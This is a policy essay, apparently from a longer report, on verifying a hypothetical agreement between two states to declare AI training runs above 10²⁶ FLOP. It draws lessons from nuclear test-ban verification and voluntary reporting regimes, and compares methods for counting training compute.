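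Those arguments were about measurement. Nobody doubted that the United States could detect a Soviet explosion of 150 kilotons. The difficulty was telling it from one of 250. Seismologists worked mainly from the first waves to arrive, which travel through the Earth's interior. They measured the height of these waves at distant stations, corrected for distance and averaged the results to obtain a magnitude, *m*. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, a widely used formula relates this to the yield *Y* in kilotons:

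*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*

A 150-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site, has a seismic magnitude of about 6.1. In Nevada, where the United States tested, the same explosion measures about 0.4 lower, because the hot rock beneath the site absorbs more of the seismic waves' energy than the old, cold rock beneath Semipalatinsk. An analyst who applied the Nevada relationship to the Soviet explosion would estimate its yield at more than 500 kilotons. American analysts knew about the difference and corrected for it, but scientists and officials argued for years over how large the correction should be. Adding stations could not settle the argument, because averaging their readings reduces random errors but not a bias they all share.

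Random errors could also make a state that tested close to the limit appear to violate it. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put the uncertainty in seismic yield estimates at about a factor of two, so most estimates for a true 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. If errors were equally likely in either direction, half of all tests exactly at the 150-kiloton limit would appear to exceed it, and so would about a quarter of tests at 120 kilotons.

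In January 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation". The Office of Technology Assessment later concluded that the overall pattern of Soviet yields was consistent with the 150-kiloton limit. The pattern was more informative than the highest estimates, because a few high estimates are expected even if every test is within the limit.

The treaty's protocol contained a remedy, which was that each side had to give the yields and locations of two past tests in each distinct part of its test sites so that the other could calibrate its formula. These figures would have improved verification, but the two sides were to exchange them only when they exchanged their instruments of ratification. Many in Washington did not want to ratify without better verification.

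### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments broke this deadlock by measuring explosions together. In the Joint Verification Experiment, Soviet scientists went to Nevada for an American test on 17 August 1988, and American scientists went to Semipalatinsk for a Soviet one on 14 September. Both explosions had yields between 100 and 150 kilotons.

The Americans favoured a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the one containing the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses showed how much of it remained at each moment. The speed of the shock wave through the rock gave the yield. This measurement did not depend on how waves travel to distant stations, so it provided an independent check on the seismic estimates. The two sides also recorded the explosions on their seismic networks and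 exchanged data on five earlier tests each.

The Soviet explosion had a magnitude of about 6. The Nevada relationship would put its yield at around 400 kilotons, far above the limit, while the Semipalatinsk formula gives a little under 120. Scientists now had a yield that both sides had measured at the Soviet site, and it supported those who had called for a large correction.

The experiment also showed that foreign teams could work at a nuclear test site without either government revealing its weapons secrets. In June 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site yield measurements for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons and inspections of the rock for those planned to exceed 35. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September, and it entered into force on 11 December 1990. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October, so every Soviet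 test that the limit restrained took place before the treaty was binding.

### SALT II and the Open Skies flights

SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, capped long-range missile launchers and bombers. The two sides attached a count of what they had at signature, 2,283 for the United States and 2,504 for the Soviet Union, much like the baseline declaration in the agreement between A and B. The Senate put the treaty aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but both sides broadly kept to its limits and checked each other with satellites. However, the Soviet Union kept roughly 2,500 launchers and bombers, about 250 of which it would have had to dismantle if the treaty had entered into force. In November 1986, after accusing Moscow of violations, the United States deliberately exceeded one of the limits by deploying another bomber with cruise missiles.

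The Open Skies Treaty allowed its members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Governments signed it in March 1992, but it entered into force only in January 2002. In the meantime, they made hundreds of trial flights by mutual agreement to test cameras, aircraft and procedures. Canada and Hungary had held the first trial in January 1990, before negotiations on the treaty began.

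### What a compute agreement would have in common with these treaties

Under the test bans and SALT II, states could see or measure much of what mattered without the other side's help. For example, they could estimate the yield of an underground explosion from seismic waves recorded in other countries. A compute agreement would be harder to verify from outside. A data centre's heat and power use may show that its machines are busy, but not how many operations went into one training run.

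B could still make a rough estimate, but it would face the same problem as the American seismologists. Suppose B assumes that 29,000 chips in A have run at 40 per cent of their top speed for 100 days, which puts the total at about 10²⁶ FLOP, right at the threshold. If the chips ran at only 30 per cent, the true total is about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and A has nothing to declare. Because of this one wrong assumption, B might accuse A of hiding a run, and it would probably repeat the mistake at every similar site.

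A joint experiment could reduce this risk. A and B could each let the other's experts measure one training run from inside a data centre and compare the result with an estimate from outside. They could use a model with no commercial or military value, so that neither side had much to hide. The experience of 1974 to 1988 suggests doing this soon after signing, without waiting for ratification.

A funded body is easier to copy, although among these cases only the CTBT had one. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty and SALT II relied on each side's own instruments and intelligence agencies. If both are willing, A and B could set up a preparatory commission by joint resolution when they sign, and use it to agree on counting rules, train staff and run the experiment. It would need far fewer sites than the test-ban network. But the CTBT's budget shows that most of the cost comes after construction, and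 a commission with two members would struggle to operate as soon as one stopped paying.

The least certain part is whether both signatories would gain from the compute agreement. Each side gave up tests under the test bans and could see that the other had done the same. The compute agreement would have both sides give up information instead, and the state that is ahead would probably give up more than it receives.

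### Did states only do what they wanted to do anyway?

Much of the restraint in these cases may have required little sacrifice. The American testing moratorium began four years before the CTBT, and France and China completed their final tests in 1996 before signing. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests by then and had more data than anyone else. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports that specialists expect other countries to test if the United States resumes, which would give them a chance to catch up. The countries that still wanted to test stayed out of the treaty. SALT II also fits this account, since the Soviet Union did not make the cuts and the United States abandoned the limits when it no longer saw them as in its interest.

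The 150-kiloton limit fits it less well. In the months before the limit took effect in 1976, the United States carried out several tests far above it. A government with no use for larger tests would have had no reason to hurry. Both sides also had warheads with yields well above 150 kilotons, which they could no longer test at full power. They accepted this restriction for more than 14 years under a treaty that neither had ratified, although each could have stopped observing the limit at any time.

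Even a state that would have held back anyway cannot expect its rivals to believe this without evidence. The monitoring was useful because it gave them some, and in the Soviet case it eventually weakened a false alarm.

As with the hurried tests of 1976, developers may bring forward the runs they would least like to declare if A and B's agreement sets a future date for the first declarations. The two-year baseline would reveal those runs later if the logs survive, but it would give B no advance warning. A and B could reduce the incentive to rush by exchanging lists, when they sign, of every run above the threshold that is already under way or planned for the next few months.

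## Whether voluntary reporting between states leads to binding rules

Before any treaty exists, State A could send State B a list each January of the past year's training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and invite B to reply with its own. Supporters expect this habit to make it easier to agree on a binding rule later. The test-ban cases are not evidence either way, because those governments had already negotiated a text. But states have exchanged voluntary reports on biological research since 1987, on arms transfers since the early 1990s and on civil plutonium since the late 1990s. A binding duty followed the arms reports. Negotiators tried and failed to agree on one for the biological reports, and China appears to have stopped reporting its plutonium after about 20 years.

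### How early reporting might lead to a binding rule

The first of three premises in the argument for early reporting is that states which report early create an expectation that others will do the same. The best-known account of how this happens is *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, by the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998). It describes three stages in the life cycle of a norm. First, committed advocates persuade a few governments. If enough governments accept the norm, others copy them quickly, even without pressure at home. Eventually people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

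Their main example is women's suffrage. Twenty states gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Sixty states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, and by their count 124 had joined the treaty by that December. In both cases the norm began to spread rapidly when about a third of the world's states had accepted it, and they suggest that this rarely happens earlier. They call this a tentative hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody had explained why the rapid spread begins when it does.

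It also matters which states accept the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it. Britain and France were critical to the landmine ban because they produced the weapons. If most large training runs took place in states A and B, the reporting scheme would achieve very little without them, even if 60 other governments declared that they had no such runs.

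The second premise is that the expectation puts pressure on states that don't report. Finnemore and Sikkink give three reasons why governments respond to this kind of peer pressure: they want legitimacy at home and abroad, they want to belong, and their leaders want others to think well of them. They also suggest recognising a norm by whether states that depart from it feel obliged to explain why. The United States, for example, gave reasons for keeping landmines in Korea. Suppose state A has reported its training runs for three years and state B has not. The norm has some force if B's ministers keep having to justify this, but if nobody asks them to, reporting is only A's own habit.

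The third premise is that routine reports and the records behind them make a binding rule easier to accept. Political scientists and lawyers discuss this idea in work on soft law, which usually means rules that are not legally binding. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal proposed a finer scale in 2000, and *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) also uses it. On this scale, a rule is harder if it obliges states more firmly, is more precise, and gives a third party more power to interpret and apply it. Abbott and Snidal argue that states often prefer softer rules because they are easier to agree on, intrude less on sovereignty and leave room to adjust when the future is uncertain. A and B could therefore start with a precise but non-binding promise, and add the legal obligation and the joint secretariat once they know what reporting involves. By then their regulators would have forms,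 trained staff and several years of figures, and each legislature could see what the duty would cost.

From 1989 governments followed a voluntary procedure for telling one another which hazardous chemicals they would accept as imports, and in 1998 they made it binding in the Rotterdam Convention. *Pathways to international cooperation* (Abbott and Snidal, 2009) studies such moves from one level of cooperation to another. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest a slower mechanism, in which officials come to trust one another by working together on technical tasks. They think confidence-building measures may work this way.

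Some of their other findings are less encouraging for compute reporting. Many new norms never reach a tipping point. Norms that protect vulnerable people from bodily harm or require legal equality seem to spread most easily between cultures. A duty to report training compute lacks that emotional appeal, but a numerical threshold would be clear, and clarity also helps a norm spread.

### Whether good compliance only shows that the promise was easy

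Five years of faithful reporting by A and B may not show that they are ready for a binding rule. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue against this kind of inference in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were responding to what they call the managerial school, scholars such as Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, who found that states mostly keep their agreements without any threat of punishment, and that most failures come from vague texts or a lack of administrative capacity. Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is good but doubt this explanation. States choose which agreements to make, so they may comply because they choose agreements that are easy to keep.

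Their measure of difficulty is depth, or how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The deeper the agreement, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the larger the punishment needed to deter it. In a simple version, a state gains *g* by cheating once and then loses *L* in each of the *n* periods for which its partner suspends cooperation. If it values each period at a fraction *δ* of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as:

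*g* ≤ *L*(*δ* + *δ*² + … + *δⁿ*)

With *δ* = 0.95, the value Downs and colleagues use, the cheater loses about 1.85 *L* from a two-period suspension and 19 *L* from a permanent one. In their example, two countries with tariffs of 100 per cent agree to reduce them. The threat of a two-period suspension can support a 5 per cent reduction. Even the threat of permanent suspension can support only about a 37 per cent reduction, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the treaty's benefits as the cuts deepen.

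The depth of a reporting scheme depends on how much it makes a state reveal that it would otherwise keep secret. If state A's companies already publish the size of their training runs, A can report those figures to state B for years while revealing almost nothing new. B could not tell from that perfect record whether A would also declare a secret run by its defence ministry. B's obvious way to punish A for hiding such a run would be to stop sending its own reports, which would deter A only if A valued those reports more than its secret.

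Downs and colleagues concede that cooperation on arms, trade and the environment "may begin with agreements that require little enforcement", but they object to assuming that it will deepen by itself. They use oil tankers to show how it can deepen. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, with little success. Later rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check a ship's equipment and certificate in port, and a day's detention cost the operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect once governments had a requirement they could check and a penalty they were willing to use.

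Reporting alone does not penalize violations. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics inhibited its response to those it knew about or suspected, according to a study that Downs and colleagues cite. If A and B want their reports to lead to a stricter rule, they also have to decide what each will do when a report is missing or false.

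### Whether soft rules displace law

Some lawyers worry that soft rules replace binding ones. Shaffer and Pollack quote Prosper Weil's warning that grading rules as more or less binding could "destabilize the whole international normative system". They also cite Jan Klabbers, who argued that soft law can provide a smokescreen for the exercise of administrative power. This worry bears on the third premise, because a government that files a voluntary report each year can tell its parliament that it has dealt with the problem. It can then use the reporting that was supposed to prepare for a treaty as a reason not to have one.

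States can have good reasons to keep reporting voluntary permanently, even when the reports arrive on time. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, connect the choice of soft law to the losses that follow when a state violates a binding rule and to uncertainty about what the rules should be in future. Both apply to training compute. A might fear that an honest counting mistake would put it in breach, and neither state can be sure that 10²⁶ FLOP will still be a sensible threshold in five years.

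Shaffer and Pollack think the result depends on whether powerful states agree on what the rules should say. When they do, nonbinding and binding rules usually build on each other. When they disagree about who gains and who loses, they use one kind of rule to weaken the other, as the United States and the European Union did in their dispute over genetically modified food. If state A wanted reports to include military training runs and state B did not, B could respond to A's early reports by starting a rival scheme for commercial runs only, recruiting other states to it and presenting it as the accepted standard.

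Voluntary reports can do harm by displacing a binding rule only if such a rule was achievable. If neither legislature would have ratified one, the reports displaced nothing. But a government might have been able to obtain ratification and not tried because the reports looked good enough. Outsiders can seldom identify such a case, because they would have to know what the government would have done without the reports.

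### Whether unverified reports create false confidence

Another objection is that a report nobody can check may be worse than none. B might reduce its own intelligence effort because A's reports look complete, which is what a dishonest A would want.

When lying is easy, an unchecked report from A should barely change B's estimate of the chance that A is hiding a large run. Suppose, using invented numbers, that B puts this chance at 20 per cent. An honest A would send a complete-looking report 95 per cent of the time, and a dishonest A would do so 90 per cent of the time. After receiving the report, B should still put the chance at about 19 per cent. If B had outside evidence that exposed half of all false reports, a report that survived this check would lower the figure to about 11 per cent, so most of the reassurance comes from the check. An unchecked report is harmless as long as B's officials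 treat it as an unverified claim, which may be difficult when their own ministers want to announce a success.

Even a false report can be useful later. Without one, state A could say it had no obligation to mention a hidden run. Once A has signed a list that omits the run, state B can compare the list with new evidence, and the omission may show that A meant to hide it. A also has to keep its false reports consistent from year to year. The biological declarations provide a test of how useful this is.

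### Declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange yearly declarations, known as confidence-building measures, starting in 1987. The declarations include information on high-security laboratories, defensive research programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. The parties regard the declarations as a political commitment. An official of the convention's support office said in an August 2025 briefing, transcribed by the United Nations, that the parties had not changed the forms since 2011.

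Participation grew slowly. Roughly 20 states filed in the first year, and only about half of the parties did in the early 2020s. Two more states joined the convention in 2025, bringing it to 190 parties, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The share of parties that file passed one third long ago, but filing did not then spread rapidly. In 2012 and 2013 the parties discussed how to raise participation, and in 2018 the support office introduced an electronic filing system.

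The declarations have also had little effect on confidence. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues name low participation, doubts about completeness and accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access as the main limits on their usefulness. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's website, *CBM Report Submissions*, lists every state that has filed but publishes a declaration only if the state consents, so researchers outside government cannot check many of them.

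The worst failure came early, when the Soviet Union filed declarations from 1987 that did not reveal its very large secret weapons programme. Western governments learned much more from a senior scientist who defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Russia then filed a declaration about its past offensive work, which the United States and Britain considered incomplete. The false reports do not seem to have made Western intelligence agencies relax, so this case is weak evidence that reporting creates false confidence. But the Soviet Union's need to keep its story consistent did not expose the programme either.

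The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) tried to make reporting binding, but nearly 40 years after the first declarations, states still have no legal duty to file them. From 1995, an Ad Hoc Group negotiated a protocol with compulsory declarations and visits to declared sites. It covered much of the same ground as the voluntary forms, and the negotiators already had a list of what to declare from years of using those forms. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk, and the talks collapsed. A new Working Group took up the subject after a review conference in 2022. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) treats confidence-building and verification as separate subjects and adds that the new group leaves the old group's mandate intact.

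### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

The UN General Assembly created the Register of Conventional Arms in December 1991. Earlier that year, a coalition had fought the Gulf War against an Iraqi army equipped largely with imported weapons. The Register invites all member states to report each year how many weapons they exported and imported in seven categories, including battle tanks, combat aircraft and warships. The first reports arrived in 1993.

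Around 90 states a year reported to the Register at first. The number exceeded 120 in the early 2000s, then fell to about half that or lower by the later 2010s. Participation was therefore well above Finnemore and Sikkink's one-third threshold from the first year, yet it still declined. Many of the reports were "nil" returns from governments that had traded no such weapons. These were easy to send and easy to stop sending, since nobody worried when a state with nothing to report stayed silent.

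The Register also reveals more about some states' arsenals than others', because countries are expected to report the tanks they import or export but not those they build for themselves. Expert groups have reviewed the Register since 1994, and Mensah and Holtom note in *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* that every group has considered giving domestic procurement the same status as transfers. The only change any of them has recommended on this point is a standard form, proposed in 2022, for states that choose to report domestic procurement.

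An unusual strength of the Register is that two governments can report the same transfer. If one reports selling 40 tanks and the other reports buying 30, a reader knows something is wrong. Such mismatches are common, often because the two states count a transfer at different moments or define a weapon differently. They show where the definitions are unclear, but they cannot reveal a sale that both sides conceal. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which China does not accept as a state. China evidently preferred not reporting to appearing to accept the American entry, and it resumed about a decade later.

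Of the three schemes, only the Register has a binding successor. The Arms Trade Treaty, adopted in 2013 and in force since December 2014, requires its parties to report their arms exports and imports every year. It covers the Register's seven categories plus small arms, and lets parties submit the same information they give the Register. This is good evidence that voluntary reports can make a legal duty easier to draft and carry out. The reports probably did less to create demand for a treaty. The campaign for it was mainly about weapons reaching war zones and abusive governments, which fits Finnemore and Sikkink's view that norms against bodily harm spread best. Two critical states also stayed outside the treaty. The United States signed but did not ratify it, and Russia never signed.

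The legal duty has not made reporting universal. The ATT Secretariat recorded 80 annual reports for 2021 and 78 for 2024, although the treaty had more than 100 parties in both years. Some parties also restrict their reports to the secretariat and other parties, so the Stimson Center (2025), an American research institute, could analyse only the public ones. The treaty has still given the older scheme some support, as the UN received 31 of the 80 reports for 2021 and 41 of the 78 for 2024 for use in the Register.

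### The plutonium guidelines

Plutonium forms in reactor fuel, and a state can separate it chemically for use in new fuel or nuclear weapons. In 1997 nine states agreed on guidelines for managing civil plutonium, under which each declares its civil stocks every year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes the declarations but does not verify them under the guidelines. IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Concerning Their Policies* (2009) lists the nine as Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, Britain and the United States, and records that all had accepted a revised paragraph on the physical protection of nuclear material.

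Britain has declared more than 100 tonnes of plutonium, while China's declaration for the end of 2016 came to about 40 kilograms, enough for about five bombs by the IAEA's planning figure of 8 kilograms each. That declaration, IAEA's *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017), appears to be China's last. The other eight states continued to make declarations into the 2020s.

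China has given no conclusive public explanation for why it stopped. During its silence, it has been building new reprocessing plants and fast reactors, which can produce plutonium suitable for weapons, and rapidly expanding its nuclear arsenal. The first declarations after 2017 would have covered years when other governments were likely to become more interested in its stock. Outside analysts now have to estimate that stock, as the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese research body, has done with satellite images and other data. The lapse gave them a reason to look, but China does not seem to have faced consequences that would make it resume reporting.

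Even an open state can file an inaccurate report. In 2014 the Japanese press reported that Japan had left about 640 kilograms of plutonium out of its declarations for two years. The plutonium was in unused fuel that an operator had loaded into a reactor and then removed without running it. Officials had excluded it because they treated fuel inside a reactor as in use. Outside experts could notice the gap because Japan also published detailed figures at home. A and B could easily have a similar dispute over whether an interrupted training run counts.

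The guidelines have not led to a binding duty to declare civil stocks. Four of the nine states (Belgium, Germany, Japan and Switzerland) already had to account for all their nuclear material to IAEA inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the public figure was a small addition. The five nuclear-weapon states have no equivalent duty covering everything they hold, and proposals for a treaty to end the production of material for weapons have been stalled for decades.

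### What went with lasting participation

China's record offers the most useful comparison because both sets of declarations come from the same country. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it has filed its biological declarations every year since 1988. A state that can complete those forms can also complete a short table of plutonium stocks, so a lack of administrative capacity, the managerial school's usual explanation, does not account for the lapse in plutonium reporting. More likely, the plutonium figures became more sensitive while the biological forms did not. In April 2026 the ministry described China's policy as "maximum nuclear transparency without compromising national security", which leaves China to decide when security comes first.

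The other cases mostly fit the same explanation. States kept reporting when their reports revealed little that they wanted to hide, or mostly repeated what inspectors or trading partners already knew. This pattern supports Downs and colleagues more than it supports the argument for early norms. It suggests that A and B could keep reporting ordinary commercial runs for a long time, but that the reports might stop when one of them began a run of military importance.

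Low sensitivity was not enough to keep governments reporting, however. Many stopped filing nil returns to the Register, even though these reveal almost nothing. The biological convention has had a permanent support office since 2007, which reminds states to file and helps them with the forms, and participation rose in the following years. But UN staff also maintained the Register throughout its decline, so an office alone cannot explain the difference. Linking reports to another duty may help more, as with the arms trade reports that now also supply the Register.

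These are associations, and three cases are too few to separate their causes when the schemes differ in subject, membership, age, sensitivity and administrative support. All three also lasted long enough to be studied, while voluntary reports that failed after a year or two would leave less of a record. One of the three schemes had a binding successor, which might have come about without any voluntary reports. AI companies' promises have sometimes preceded laws too, but a legislature can impose a law on a company, whereas A and B would each have to consent to a treaty.

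A larger comparison would not easily solve the problem. If states that reported regularly to the Register joined the Arms Trade Treaty sooner than others, the habit of reporting might have made the treaty easier to accept. It is just as possible that governments with little to hide were more willing to do both. A better test would need something that changed reporting without changing a government's attitude to the treaty. For example, researchers could compare states that happened by chance to receive help filling in the forms with states that did not.

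## Counting the compute of a training run and choosing when to report it

State A and State B have agreed to declare training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but two honest engineers can count the same run differently. They may use different formulas or disagree about which computation to include. The states also have to decide when a company knows enough about a planned run to report it.

### Two ways to count

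One method starts from the model. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer first runs the data through the model, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). It then works backwards to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more. For a model with *N* parameters and *D* training tokens, the training compute *C* is therefore roughly:

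*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Meta pre-trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) cites a more detailed calculation that includes this computation and comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 7 per cent more. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so *N* should include only those.

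The other method starts from the hardware:

*C* = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve in practice, usually between 20 and 60 per cent for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It reported about 30.84 million chip-hours for the model and a utilisation of 38 to 43 per cent. At 40 per cent, the calculation is:

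(30.84 × 10⁶ hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is about 16 per cent more than the simple model formula gives. Training on long texts explains part of the gap, and the chip-hours may include some training after the 15.6 trillion tokens. Both results are well below 10²⁶, so the agreement between A and B would not have covered this run.

Each method has practical drawbacks. The model formula requires the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which many developers keep secret. The hardware formula reveals less about the model and works for any training technique, but it cannot separate two jobs that share the same chips. It also requires the chip's peak speed for the number format used in training. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format throws the estimate off by about a factor of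 two.

### Combining the two estimates

The two methods often disagree by more than they do for Llama. Erben and colleagues compared them on 23 models with enough public information to use both, and the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The standard deviation was 0.68, so the gap was much larger for some models. They wrote their study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, which published it without endorsing its conclusions.

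The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that the regulator compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. Suppose a company in State A estimates a run at 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the model and 1.12 × 10²⁶ from the hardware. It would have to declare the run under the hardware estimate but not under the model estimate. The geometric mean is about 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below the threshold. An annex to the study names the harmonic mean instead, which is never higher than the geometric mean and is about 9.3 × 10²⁵ here. States A and B would have to specify which of the two the regulator should use.

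Averaging also reduces the benefit of understating one estimate, since halving it lowers the geometric mean by only about 30 per cent. But averaging cannot correct an error that affects both estimates, such as leaving out a whole stage of training.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are less demanding. Developers may choose either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent and document their assumptions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them. If A and B copied the 30 per cent margin, a company could honestly report 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a run that used slightly more than 10²⁶. A and B could avoid arguments about such cases by asking for a report whenever the estimate exceeds about 7.7 × 10²⁵. A company just above that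 line would then have to file a report that may prove unnecessary, but this is a small burden as long as reporting does not restrict the run.

### What belongs in the total

Most published estimates of training compute cover only the final pre-training run, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article. These estimates leave out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and any computation used to produce training data. Developers increasingly train on synthetic data, which other models generate. They also use auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

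Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly changes the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on that model's current state. The Commission's starting rule is wider, and says developers should generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The table compares the two approaches on the main cases.

| Computation | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
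|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | Leave out if other models could reuse the data | Count, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Training auxiliary models | Usually leave out; count if the auxiliary and main models train together and depend on each other | Leave out |
| Merging specialised versions of one model | Count the shared base once and add the extra training of each version | Count the training of the weights that the developer combines |
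| Building a new model from the parameters of several existing ones | Count only the constituent with the most compute | Count the training of all the parameters used |
| Failed or discarded experiments | Leave out | Leave out if only the developer's staff learned from them |
| Minor techniques | May go untracked if together they use less than 20 per cent of the total | No separate allowance, but a 30 per cent margin on the whole estimate |

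The two rules differ most for models built from other models. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into one mixture of experts. The Commission would count 10²⁶ FLOP, while Erben and colleagues would still count 10²⁵ because they doubt that combining models creates many new abilities. They acknowledge that a developer could use their rule to hide compute, but know of no evidence that anyone does. The Commission's rule looks safer for A and B. It may exaggerate what the combined model can do, but the only consequence would be an extra report.

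The Commission's rule on synthetic data is harder to apply. It covers a developer that generates its own private data, but not one that downloads a public data set on which somebody else spent as much compute. The Commission makes this exception because synthetic data on the public internet may be impossible to tell from other public data. Erben and colleagues cite UltraFeedback, a public data set whose makers used 17 models, many of them from companies that have not disclosed their training compute. Erben and colleagues would leave all reusable synthetic data out of the count, but they concede that this fits poorly with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

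Their 20 per cent allowance is meant to spare developers from tracking every small computation. They chose the figure because the two counting methods still differ from their geometric mean by nearly that much, and they note that thresholds usually distinguish between runs that differ by a factor of ten. The allowance is reasonable for a rough filter but causes problems near the threshold. For example, a company that counted 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and left out 2 × 10²⁵, or 18 per cent of the total, would stay below A and B's threshold although it had used 1.1 × 10²⁶. The regulator could ask for a full count whenever the partial count comes within 20 per cent of the threshold. Erben and colleagues would let the authority request a count of particular techniques, but mainly because of the risks those techniques pose.

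Excluding failed experiments makes sense when a regulator wants to classify a finished model. A and B's agreement covers runs whether or not they lead to a product, so A would still have to declare a failed run above 10²⁶ FLOP separately. But A would not have to declare a hundred experiments of 10²⁵ FLOP each, so B would not learn about them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sets out a counting method in its brief *Measuring Training Compute*. The brief describes training compute as a useful proxy for capability until more direct measures mature. Erben and colleagues adopt most of the Forum's technical method. They think it needs additions to capture the cumulative total that the AI Act refers to, and they do not follow the Forum on fixed reporting timelines. The Commission departs further from the Forum's method by counting the compute used to generate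 private synthetic data. Two companies using different methods could therefore report different figures for identical runs, so A and B need a single counting rule for both countries.

### Reinforcement learning, continuous training and borrowed models

The choice of rule would probably have made little difference for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, one of its main later stages, took about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or 1 per cent of the pre-training compute. Later training can now take a much larger share. They estimate that share at about 20 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning.

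The compute used in reinforcement learning is hard to count because the model spends much of the time generating answers. This resembles inference, but it is part of the training run because the answers are used for training. Suppose a model generates 100 answers to each question and trains only on the best ten. Generating a token takes about 2*N* operations, and training on one takes about 6*N*. If all the answers have the same length, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. Applying the 6*ND* formula only to the ten chosen answers would count 60 of the 260 units, or 23 per cent.

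The omission can be much larger. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to search for each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on the result, so more than 99 per cent of the computation went into creating the training data. Erben and colleagues would count the search because the moves depended on the program's current state, and the Commission would count it because its rules include the generation of any training data that are not publicly accessible. The hardware formula includes the search automatically, but it needs separate utilisation figures for generating answers and for training on them, because the two use the chips differently.

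When a company keeps training a model, it can be unclear where one run ends and the next begins. A company might pre-train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then use 5 × 10²⁴ on updates every month. If each update counted as a separate run, no run would reach the 10²⁶ threshold and the company would never have to declare anything. The Commission treats everything the same developer does to a model after its large pre-training run starts, including training after release, as part of one model's life. Counted this way, the total reaches the threshold after four months.

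A company that always builds on its previous model would then have a single total that only grows. Once that total passed the threshold, B would learn nothing from it about later updates. A and B could require a new report each time the total grows by, say, half. Erben and colleagues suggest a different trigger for the first report. The company would notify the regulator when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

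The third difficulty arises when one developer extends another's model. The Commission treats the second developer as responsible for the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the second developer can neither find out nor estimate that figure, and the original model is already in the AI Act's "systemic risk" category, the limit is a third of the Act's threshold for that category, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission uses a proportion because training on the same amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model.

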